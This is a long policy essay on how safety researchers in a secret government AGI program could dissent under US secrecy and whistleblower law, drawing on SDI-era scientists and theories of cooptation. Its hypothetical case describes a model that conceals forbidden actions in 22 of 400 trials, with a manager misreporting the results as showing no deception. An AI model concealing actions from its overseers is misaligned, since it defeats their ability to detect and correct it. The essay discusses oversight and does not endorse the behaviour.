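Snepp still lost. The justices reasoned that he had breached the trust placed in him, because a former employee who relies on his own judgment may reveal something harmful without realising it. They let the government take all his profits from the book, which had already earned him about $60,000. They also thought the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on him even without a written agreement.

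Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp's book had not revealed any. The majority answered that the government needed a dependable way to check a book before publication. But if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides had failed to agree, the CIA would have had to ask a court to stop him.

#### The challenge in *Edgar v. Haines*

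Five former officials later challenged the system of prepublication review, arguing that its rules were vague, covered too much and set no binding deadlines. The appeals judges allowed them to sue because the system had plausibly led them to censor themselves, but upheld the system. Niemeyer compared the review to a funnel: authors submit a lot so that officials can remove a little. He also held that by signing the agreements, the five had given up their right to object to review as such. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. The institute's director called the review policies "simply indefensible"; the institute had helped bring the lawsuit.

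The five had not asked the judges to rule on any particular deletion. An author can still appeal within the agency and then argue in court that a passage is not properly classified, although judges usually defer to officials on that.

A former insider can publish opinions, public facts and unclassified research, after any review the agency requires. They could argue that Congress should pay for outside tests of every new model, but they could not cite the classified test that convinced them. This would hold even if the test leaked, because leaked information remains classified, and confirming a newspaper story may reveal more than the newspaper did.

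### Why a clearance is hard to defend

The government can punish a researcher by denying them a clearance, without accusing them of revealing anything. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base had lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance over past criminal convictions and a drinking problem. The Supreme Court decided that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had judged him correctly. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might reveal secrets is a job for the executive branch.

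An official who wanted to remove a troublesome safety researcher could therefore question their clearance instead of their work. The researcher would normally get a written explanation and a chance to reply, but the people deciding would also belong to the executive branch. In 2000 a federal appeals court applied the *Egan* rule to a State Department employee who said he had lost his clearance for whistleblowing. Courts may still hear some constitutional claims against an agency, but these are slow and difficult. Fame offers little protection. Oppenheimer was famous when he lost his clearance in 1954.

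### Secrets from outside the government

A researcher who has never had a clearance is much freer to speak. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order cited in Standard Form 312, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. An independent researcher who discovers a fault that a secret program has already found can therefore normally publish it.

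Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, no matter who thought of it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The government tested this power in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. A federal judge ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to print his article. Six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then printed the article. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress weapons information that a private citizen has worked out alone.

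AI has no known equivalent of the nuclear rule. Such a law would remove much of the advantage of staying outside. It would also be harder to apply, because the methods that make a secret model safer might be useful in every commercial chatbot, while few businesses need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb.

The government could make a lot of private AI research secret by paying for it, without a new law. If a lab studied deception under a classified contract, officials could restrict the results.

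### Lawful routes for a warning

A researcher who signs Standard Form 312 keeps the right to report wrongdoing. The U.S. government expressly preserves existing rights to communicate with Congress and to tell an inspector general about lawbreaking, gross waste or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Inspectors general investigate misconduct in their own agencies and have staff with clearances.

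For the intelligence agencies, Congress set out a procedure in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

1. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and pass it to the head of the agency.
3. The head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate.
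4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on doing so securely.

Congress has since amended the procedure, so a researcher would need current legal advice. An urgent concern includes serious problems in running an intelligence activity and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A complaint that someone had falsified a test would therefore have a much better chance of succeeding than a complaint that the program was moving too fast.

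The procedure can also fail when the employee follows it correctly. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers said it did not meet the legal definition of urgent, partly because they thought it did not concern an intelligence activity. The acting director of national intelligence held the complaint back, and the congressional committees received it about a month after he did. Government lawyers could make the same argument about a complaint from an AGI program, since training a general-purpose AI system is not obviously an intelligence activity.

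The 1998 act did not protect whistleblowers from retaliation. President Obama tried to fill that gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade officials to punish lawful whistleblowing, including by withdrawing a clearance. A whistleblower who lost their case within the agency could ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it. But the panel could only recommend a remedy, and the head of the agency decided whether to grant it.

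Congress put much of the directive into law in 2014 and extended protection to more contractors in 2018. It left enforcement largely to the executive branch, so a researcher who suffered retaliation would usually have to seek help from the branch that retaliated. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

#### The AI whistleblower bill

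In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill specifically for people who work on AI. It would forbid employers to punish staff for reporting certain security failures, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Staff could report to their managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double the lost pay.

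Twenty-two campaign groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

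A House proposal might have offered another way. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a June 2026 draft that included whistleblower protections, but its sponsors later split it into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Grassley's bill would probably do little to protect whistleblowers who do classified work. It would protect only lawful acts, and it contains no exception to the secrecy rules. An employee of a private lab under government contract might be covered if they reported through an authorised channel. A government employee probably would not be, because the bill defines an employer as a person or entity engaged in commerce. The bill also has no provision on security clearances, so a company could dismiss a whistleblower for losing the clearance their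 job required, and even a court order for their reinstatement might not restore their access to the building.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find gaps in the bill that would matter outside secret programs too. Researchers at independent testing organisations often examine a lab's models as partners rather than as employees or contractors, so the bill might not cover them if they saw the lab misreport their results. Gitau and colleagues want to extend it to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also object that an employer could defend itself by arguing that almost any response to the danger, however inadequate, was a proper one.

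Some proposals would protect people who went public after official routes had failed or when the danger was imminent, but even these would exclude classified information.

### A misreported safety test

Suppose a researcher works for an AI company under contract to a secret program run by an intelligence agency. Their team runs 400 trials to test whether a new model conceals actions it has been told not to take. It does so in 22 of them. A manager blames all 22 on faulty test equipment and tells the program's director that the team found no deception. The researcher reads the records and concludes that at least 15 cases were real. The program will start training a more capable model in four weeks.

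The researcher should first find out what happened, perhaps by asking the manager, on the classified system, why the report left out the 22 trials. The manager might have a good explanation. If not, the researcher would have a dated record that others could find later. They must not take a copy home, because keeping classified records without permission can be a crime even if nobody else sees them.

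| Person | May the researcher describe the 22 trials? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and cleared colleagues on the test | Yes | They may move the researcher to other work |
| Cleared friend in another compartment | Only if the program confirms that the friend needs to know | Loss of clearance |
| Program director | Yes, through a secure channel | The director may side with the manager |
| Inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | Retaliation, which is illegal but hard to prove |
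| Intelligence committees | Yes, by the authorised procedure | The complaint may arrive late or not qualify |
| Another member of Congress | Not without advice on whether the law allows it | Loss of clearance and possible prosecution |
| Private lawyer | Only an unclassified outline, unless the government has authorised the lawyer to hear more | Accidental disclosure |
| Spouse, outside safety researcher or journalist | No | Loss of job and clearance, and prosecution |

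How the researcher words the complaint could decide what happens to it. An investigator can check the claim that "the report of 3 March said there was no deception, but the records show 22 apparent cases", whereas "the director should not train the next model" looks like a policy disagreement. The case is stronger if anyone gave the same false summary to Congress.

The process is slow even if everyone obeys the law. The inspector general and the agency head may together take 21 of the 28 days, which leaves seven. If the researcher first spends a week trying to settle the matter with the manager, the complaint could reach the committees on the day training starts. The committees could then ask questions or threaten the program's budget, but they could not order the program to stop that day.

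At that point the researcher could stay and keep objecting, as Roy Woodruff did inside the Livermore laboratory when he thought colleagues were overselling a missile-defence weapon. Or they could resign. Reviewers would probably let them say they left because they disagreed over safety, but probably not that the program hid the results of a deception test, because the test's existence could itself be secret.

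Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But a researcher who believes a report was classified for one of these reasons still cannot publish it. They would have to challenge the classification through official channels and keep silent while they waited.

### What other researchers lose

The former officials in *Edgar v. Haines* give some idea of how review affects what people write. Review took about three months for Timothy Edgar's book on surveillance, six for Richard Immerman's history of the CIA, and seven for Mark Fallon's book. Melvin Goodman had submitted nine books, and most took less than two months, but one took eleven. Immerman said he appealed and eventually published about 80% of what reviewers had first removed. Edgar did not appeal, partly because he wanted to stay on good terms with the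 reviewers.

They also gave up some writing. Fallon turned down invitations to write articles, and Edgar said he had dropped some pieces and changed others. These five sued over the system, so their experience was probably worse than average, and the court dismissed the case before anyone had to prove these claims. None of them was an AI researcher, but delays like theirs would do more damage in a field where a model can be out of date within months.

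An AI researcher who studied deception inside the program and then returned to a university to study it in public might also be unable to tell which of their ideas had come from secret work. They could submit every paper for review, which would also delay their students and co-authors, or they could change subject. Even two years in the program could then take one of the few experts on deception out of public research for good.

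Cryptography shows what can happen when researchers keep a known weakness secret. By 1974 IBM researchers had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They used the method to strengthen a new American encryption standard, but kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and several ciphers designed in the meantime proved weak against it. Secrecy did help by keeping the attack from rivals, but the designers of those ciphers could have avoided the weakness if they had known about it.

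A secret AGI program could create the same problem with safety results. Its staff might find, for example, that a popular method of detecting deception stops working in more capable models. Publishing that finding might help a rival or show how far the program had got, but keeping it secret would leave private labs relying on a test the government knew was unreliable. Meanwhile, the program's staff could read everything outside researchers published, so they would learn more from the field than they shared with it.

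The law allows a more open program. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, and they may choose to release other results. Before joining, a researcher could ask for a written guide to the kinds of safety findings the program would treat as unclassified. The researcher could reasonably ask that these include general methods for testing models and warnings about faults in systems already on the market.

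## Who corrected the technical claims for missile defence in the 1980s

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. Its scientists looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles as they rose, and their warheads as they coasted through space or fell towards their targets. Many of the proposed weapons were lasers or particle beams in orbit. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, ran the program, and much of the work was secret.

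Some scientists thought the missile defence program's supporters were exaggerating. One objected inside a weapons laboratory, and another resigned from an advisory panel. Thousands refused the program's money, and a group with access to classified information reviewed the beam weapons for a scientific society. Their choices are easier to compare than those of the bomb physicists, who had faced different leaders and different weapons, because these scientists were all responding to the same program within about four years.

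### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

An X-ray laser would use a nuclear explosion in space to produce X-ray beams that would strike missiles just before the blast destroyed the laser. Roy Woodruff was the associate director responsible for this work at the Livermore laboratory. Edward Teller, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb, had helped found Livermore and could write directly to Reagan's officials.

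In December 1983 Teller told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction to say that the agreement was only "qualitative", a looser match, and that many questions of physics remained. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, would recognise Teller as a "technical optimist".

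A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a more powerful design called Super-Excalibur. He said a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if it had the missiles in view. Super-Excalibur was still mostly a theory, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He added that at current funding even the original design could not reach its goal that century. Batzel stopped this letter too. He objected to its budget figures and suggested that Woodruff speak to Nitze in person.

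Woodruff corrected the technical claims. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit by the office that investigates government spending for Congress, reports that he briefed Nitze for about two hours in February 1985. They discussed several missile-defence subjects, and Woodruff said he went through Teller's letter in considerable detail. He had also met Keyworth briefly the year before. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, so Nitze had Teller's letter on file but only his memory of Woodruff's reply. Woodruff never put his case to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. He also failed to get a meeting with William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed.

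Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. At about the same time, the magazine *Science* reported that badly calibrated instruments had made an X-ray laser test look more successful than it was. Batzel said the resignation was unrelated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*.

Woodruff later said the laboratory had forced him out and demoted him to entry-level status. He filed a grievance in April 1987 with the University of California, which ran Livermore. That October a group opposed to SDI released the details. Within days the university promised him a "suitable" job and congressional investigators began an inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*.

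#### What the auditors concluded

GAO's audit did not vindicate Woodruff. It found that most of the statements he objected to resembled Livermore's official statements, including some of his own. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth, Woodruff had written that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Soon after Teller's letters about Super-Excalibur, Woodruff mentioned its goal in a presentation to a group of senators. Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller and Wood had been accurate. John Foster, who later served on Drell's panel on weapons safety, investigated for the Energy Department and reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled.

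However, the auditors did not try to decide who was right. They took the laboratory's official statements as their standard, although the laboratory wanted money for the laser. They also did not check its records for statements like the most extravagant claim, the one about the desk-sized weapon. Batzel himself told a House committee in February 1986 that there were "no data at this stage of the game" to support that claim. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff, told the auditors that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not. Woodruff was probably right about the main points, but his own optimistic reports made his complaint much easier to dismiss. Safety staff in an AGI program could damage their credibility in the same way if they approved hopeful summaries of test results to avoid conflict.

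Super-Excalibur faced budget cuts by the time the audit came out in July 1988. When asked about Woodruff's charges, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to disagree in public (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). A congressman later called the audit "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked the auditors to retract it, but they refused (The Scientist, *National Lab Briefs*, 1989).

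### David Parnas and the software

In May 1985 the SDI office invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing that missile defence would need. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He had advised the US Navy's research laboratory since 1972 and did not object to military work in general. He resigned on 28 June and sent the office eight short essays explaining why.

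In most engineering, small changes have small effects. If a beam holds nine tonnes and eleven tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold ten. Parnas (1985) explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that engineers cannot make this inference about software, because a tiny difference in the input can make a program run a sequence of instructions that nobody has checked. Computer chips also have an enormous number of possible states, but engineers build them from many copies of small circuits that they can test completely. Large programs lack this repetition, and they become reliable only after people have used them in real conditions and fixed what went wrong.

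Parnas argued that SDI would make this kind of testing and repair impossible:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack.
- Nobody could test the whole system realistically before a war.
- The war would last about an hour, which would leave no time to find faults and fix them.
- The computers would have to meet strict deadlines even if the enemy had destroyed part of the network, and nobody could know in advance which part or how many targets there would be.

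He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the software, even if it happened to work, and that better programmers or more money would not change this.

#### The panel's reply

The remaining members, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, published their answer, *Summer Study 1985*, in December 1985. It concluded that the software would be feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But the members harshly criticized the contractors, several of whom had designed the weapons first and treated the control software as something to add later, for less than 5% of the total cost.

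The panel wanted a much looser design, in which small groups of satellites would choose most of their own targets and share information when they could. The members estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20% and would make the system much harder to test.

They also argued that engineers could test a loosely coordinated defence in parts and predict the performance of the whole from the results. Planners could do the same for an American nuclear attack, which nobody had ever tested in full. If a missile hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, they could assume that about 80% of the whole force would do so, because one missile's failure rarely causes another's.

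Parnas debated the question at MIT in 1985 with Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had both stayed on the panel. When Cohen mentioned the space shuttle, which also depended on complex software, Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch, but the president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) describes a course Bowyer built around the debate. He summarises the exchange, in terms he admits are oversimplified, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and he thinks Parnas was essentially correct.

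This is a little unfair to the panel, whose report did discuss testing. But the panel's answer works only if the parts fail independently. If every satellite ran the same software and an unfamiliar decoy exposed a fault in it, they could all fail at once. Tests based on American guesses about Soviet decoys might never reveal the fault. An AGI program would have the same problem if it ran thousands of copies of one model.

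#### Why he could speak so soon

Parnas held a security clearance, but everything the panel discussed as a group was unclassified, so he did not have to leave out his best evidence. A file list in the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* shows his letter and essays among National Security Council staff papers from that month. Two journals had published the essays by the end of 1985. In early December he told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

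He gave up his seat and the fee, and some scientists said he had judged an undeveloped idea too quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. His influence is harder to judge. The panel thanked him in its report and called the control of the battle the "paramount strategic defense problem", but an earlier government study had warned against leaving the software until last. His resignation did make the dispute public, and the program's supporters then had to explain how anyone could trust the system.

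### The boycott

The SDI office began recruiting university scientists in spring 1985 and received about 3,000 inquiries. Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They warned in the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to a dubious program when it was seeking more support in Congress.

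By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). In May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000.

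Nobody seems to have measured how much research the boycott prevented, but it probably did not slow the program much. Simon Worden, an aide to SDI's director, pointed out that very little of the work was basic research, the kind that universities mostly do. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories often could not choose who paid for their work, so signing the boycott pledge might have meant promising to resign. A dozen of them organised a letter to Congress instead, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

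The pledge made it much harder for officials to claim that academic scientists supported SDI. The signatures could not show what other physicists thought, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists. Respondents considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists who opposed building the shield would therefore not have objected to the work that the signers refused.

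Signers who had never wanted SDI money gave up little, but those who relied on other Pentagon grants had more reason to worry. Donald Hicks, who was about to become an under secretary of defence, told senators in July 1985 that he was not keen to fund even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims. There were also complaints about pressure from the boycott's supporters. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had deep doubts about SDI himself, urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. But a Cornell vice-president saw no real threat there to scientists who wanted SDI money, according to Physics Today.

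A boycott might slow an AGI program more, because much of the work would depend on a small number of AI specialists. But the organisers would have to persuade those specialists to join, and signatures from thousands of professors would matter mainly as publicity.

### The Physical Society's review

The American Physical Society, the main organisation of US physicists, authorised a study of beam weapons in November 1983. A senior Pentagon official encouraged the study, hoping it would help unite scientists behind Reagan's aims. The study group included university physicists as well as staff from Sandia, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and the US Military Academy. Its leaders were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser.

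The members had access to secrets and a lot of help from government laboratories. Their conclusions appear in Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*:

- Chemical lasers, the closest to being ready, had produced somewhat more than 200 kilowatts with acceptable beams. They needed at least 100 times as much, or more than 20 megawatts.
- Excimer lasers, which would fire from the ground at mirrors in space, needed at least 10,000 times as much energy in each pulse.
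- The Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even if the defence stopped 80% of them at the start, 100,000 or more would still be coming.
- The weapons and sensors in orbit might need a hundred or more nuclear reactors for everyday power, and it was "highly questionable" whether they would survive an attack.

The group estimated that scientists would need at least a decade of intensive research to find out whether beam weapons could work. The X-ray laser had produced a beam, but nobody had shown that it could become a useful weapon. Woodruff had wanted to tell Keyworth much the same more than three years earlier. The group also pointed out that a Soviet X-ray laser would seriously threaten the satellites on which an American shield depended.

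#### Seven months in security review

The group submitted what it considered an unclassified report on 25 September 1986. In December the SDI office replied that roughly half of it was secret. Members went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, then rewrote many passages using their own calculations or published sources. The State Department, the Energy Department and the three military services also had to read the report's 800 typed pages.

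In March 1987 Patel received a version with so much removed that the group refused to accept it. He negotiated, and officials restored some of the material. The Society released the report on 23 April, 210 days after submitting it, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. Some SDI staff had pushed the other agencies to finish, so obstruction was not the only reason for the delay. By then, officials wanted to deploy weapons that destroyed missiles by hitting them, which the group had not been asked to study.

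The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) objected that the APS study drew misleading conclusions about all of SDI from beam weapons alone and did not justify its estimate of how long the research would take. The objection about scope was a fair warning to readers, although the study had stated its limits clearly. Robert Park, who ran the APS public affairs office, wrote in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* that the only technical challenge came from Wood and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos. Canavan published a 70-page critique, and Bloembergen and Patel answered him on ten issues in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*.

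The SDI office's own beam-weapons branch included the study in a collection it sent out for discussion. Officials could hardly dismiss the authors as uninformed after letting them see the secret work. The security review was meant only to remove secrets, but it also gave readers some confidence that the government had found no obvious errors.

### Whether the critics misjudged the program

Program officials thought many critics were attacking a goal SDI did not have. Worden complained in 1986 of a persistent "misconception" among physicists that the aim was a "perfect defense". He said his office was looking for better ways to deter war and control arms. Even a defence that let some warheads through might help deter war, because a Soviet planner who could not predict which ones would get through would be less confident of destroying America's missiles in a surprise attack. More of the surveyed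 physicists agreed than disagreed that a defence could probably protect hardened targets such as missile silos, but two-thirds considered it improbable that one could protect the whole population.

But the larger goal came from Reagan, not the critics. He had announced it on television, and it remained the stated goal during SDI's early years, according to the Online Ethics Center's *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. By January 1985, the government was also describing SDI as research that might strengthen deterrence. Much of the disagreement between Parnas and the Eastport members arose because he judged the software by Reagan's promise, while they expected early versions only to make Soviet planners uncertain. Officials could use the larger goal to win public support and cite the smaller one when scientists objected.

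Some supporters later argued that SDI had been worthwhile even if it could never have worked, because the Soviet Union strained itself trying to respond. Historians dispute how much difference that made. If the supporters are right, public corrections may have weakened this effect by giving Soviet leaders less reason to fear SDI. But that would not justify misleading American officials. Nitze was negotiating over these weapons and needed to know what they could do.

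Leaders of an AGI program could change their goal in the same way, from building a safe system to building one that is safer than a rival's. Before a test, a researcher could ask them to write down what the system must do and how often it may fail. Critics would then have a fixed standard for judging the result.

### Speed, cost and effect

| Course | What it revealed | How soon | Cost to the scientists | Effect on Congress and budgets |
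|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff's objections | Doubts about secret test results and designs | He drafted a correction within six days, but the public learned of it nearly four years later | His post and, he said, his status | An audit that reached no verdict; the laser later faced cuts |
| Parnas's resignation | Why nobody could trust the software | Within months | His seat and $1,000 a day | Testimony to Congress; no clear effect on money |
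| The boycott | How many academics opposed SDI | More than 40 campuses within months | Possible grants | None that anyone measured |
| The Physical Society's study | How far beam weapons were from working | About three and a half years after the Society authorised it | A large part of the members' time for a year and a half | A public technical reference; no measured effect on budgets |

Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but its budget grew from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to more than $3 billion in fiscal 1987. Any cuts are hard to credit to one group of scientists, because members of Congress were also worried about the deficit and arms control treaties. In January 1985, 62% of Americans in a CBS News and *New York Times* survey thought a shield could work. In November, after Parnas's resignation and the start of the boycott, 58% did, a drop small enough that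 it could be chance.

Parnas was quick partly because his argument did not depend on secret information. Anyone could check his reasoning about software, but only people with access could say how bright a laser had been. In an AGI program, a researcher could similarly explain in public why a type of test cannot show that a model is honest, but only someone inside could say that the program's latest model had failed such a test.

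The Physical Society had the best combination of access and credibility, but its method would be too slow for AI. It took 41 months from authorising the study to releasing it, and an AGI program might replace its leading model several times in that period. Reviewers would need clearances and permanent access before a dispute began, and officials would need a deadline for releasing the reviewers' findings. Reviewers would also need permission to keep examining the program when it changed direction, or they might publish a report on a system it had already abandoned.

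## How institutions absorb or punish dissenters

Reviewers with clearances and permanent access could keep up with an AGI program much better than the Physical Society's group could have. They would also spend years among the people they were judging and depend on them for access. That closeness can lead to cooptation, in which an organisation takes in its critics and they oppose it less without gaining real power over what it does. Organisations also punish critics, and seeing a colleague punished can make it more attractive to stay inside and keep quiet.

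### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick introduced the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and tried to improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. Selznick did fieldwork there in the early 1940s to study how this promise affected the agency.

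The sociologist Philip Selznick defined cooptation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert threats to its stability or existence. According to the dictionary entry *co-optation*, organisations may choose these people for their status, their specialist knowledge or the trouble they could cause. A famous safety researcher could be chosen for all three reasons.

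Selznick distinguished between sharing power and sharing only the appearance of it. In what he called formal cooptation, outsiders get visible posts and some of the administrative work, but insiders still make the real decisions. The Tennessee Valley Authority did this with associations of local farmers, which helped run its fertiliser demonstrations.

Informal cooptation happens when an organisation quietly gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) left its farm program largely to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby for better-off farmers. These allies defended the agency politically. In return, the TVA sided with them against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around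 its reservoirs.

The colleges changed the Tennessee Valley Authority, while the farmers' associations mostly carried out its plans. Researchers who join an AGI program one at a time will probably be treated more like the farmers' associations. Anyone offered a seat on a program's safety board would do well to ask which decisions the board has reversed.

Researchers who joined as a group, with something the program badly needed, might do better. *New Organizational Leadership*, which is about states and international organisations that enlist private groups, draws on Selznick's finding that cooptation can shift leadership from one organisation to another. But the groups that gain influence this way may not be the ones that need it most. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* used five years of performance data from 500 organisations to argue that partners in a network can bias an organisation towards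 its more advantaged clients. If an AGI program consulted widely, AI companies might benefit much more than public interest groups.

*Power Plays* re-examines the TVA's early history and puts more weight than Selznick does on open conflict and domination. If that account is right, the bargain with the farm lobby was only part of what happened, but the distinction between holding a post and having power still applies.

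### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members and customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. He concluded that the trucks had made things worse, because the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to them. The state covered the railways' losses, so their managers hardly suffered when these customers left.

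If the most worried researchers resigned from a state AGI program whose budget was safe, the main effect could be that its managers lost their critics.

Hirschman thought complaints worked best when leaders believed that the people complaining might leave. Leaders also have to care about losing them. Suppose a researcher asks for a test that would delay the program by four weeks, and replacing the researcher would delay it by ten. If the leaders think there is a 20% chance of a resignation, refusing would delay the program by two weeks on average, so they refuse. They would agree only if they put the chance above 40%. In general, the threat works if *p* × *L* > *r*, where *p* is the chance of a resignation, *L* is the delay from losing the person and *r* is the delay from granting the request. If ten such researchers threatened to leave together, and losing them all would delay the program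 by 100 weeks, a chance of just over 4% would be enough. Leaders might still refuse if they feared that agreeing would invite more threats.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The case is evidence that threatening to leave together works, but not that staff will do it for safety, because these employees were defending an executive against the board that oversaw him.

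Hirschman valued loyalty because it keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and gives them a reason to complain instead. But he also expected people who had endured a lot to join an organisation to be slow to admit that anything was wrong. This could apply to researchers who go through a long security investigation and move to a remote site to join a government program.

He also described a trap that applies well to AGI. Someone who stops buying a bad product escapes it, but an official who resigns over a dangerous policy still has to live with the results. As the policy gets worse, the reasons to resign grow stronger, but resigning also becomes harder because it seems more important to stay and prevent the worst.

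Hirschman's theory is better at suggesting what to look for than at predicting what people will do. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* attributes much theoretical confusion and inconsistent empirical results to the failure to express the theory mathematically.

### The "favorite dove"

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and then on the National Security Council staff as the United States went deeper into the Vietnam War. He left in 1966 and became a historian at Harvard. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) tries to explain why the doubters in government made so little difference.

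Thomson thought the dissenters' colleagues had tamed them by being nice to them. The dissenters wanted to remain insiders and their colleagues wanted a clear conscience, so the colleagues made them feel welcome. Thomson's superior at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the most important dissenter on Vietnam within the Johnson administration. Once he began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as devil's advocate, and they asked him to speak from time to time as the war escalated. In his essay "How Could Vietnam Happen?", James Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given his side a full hearing. Albert Hirschman discussed the essay in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and pointed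 out that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, which makes his objections easy for colleagues to discount.

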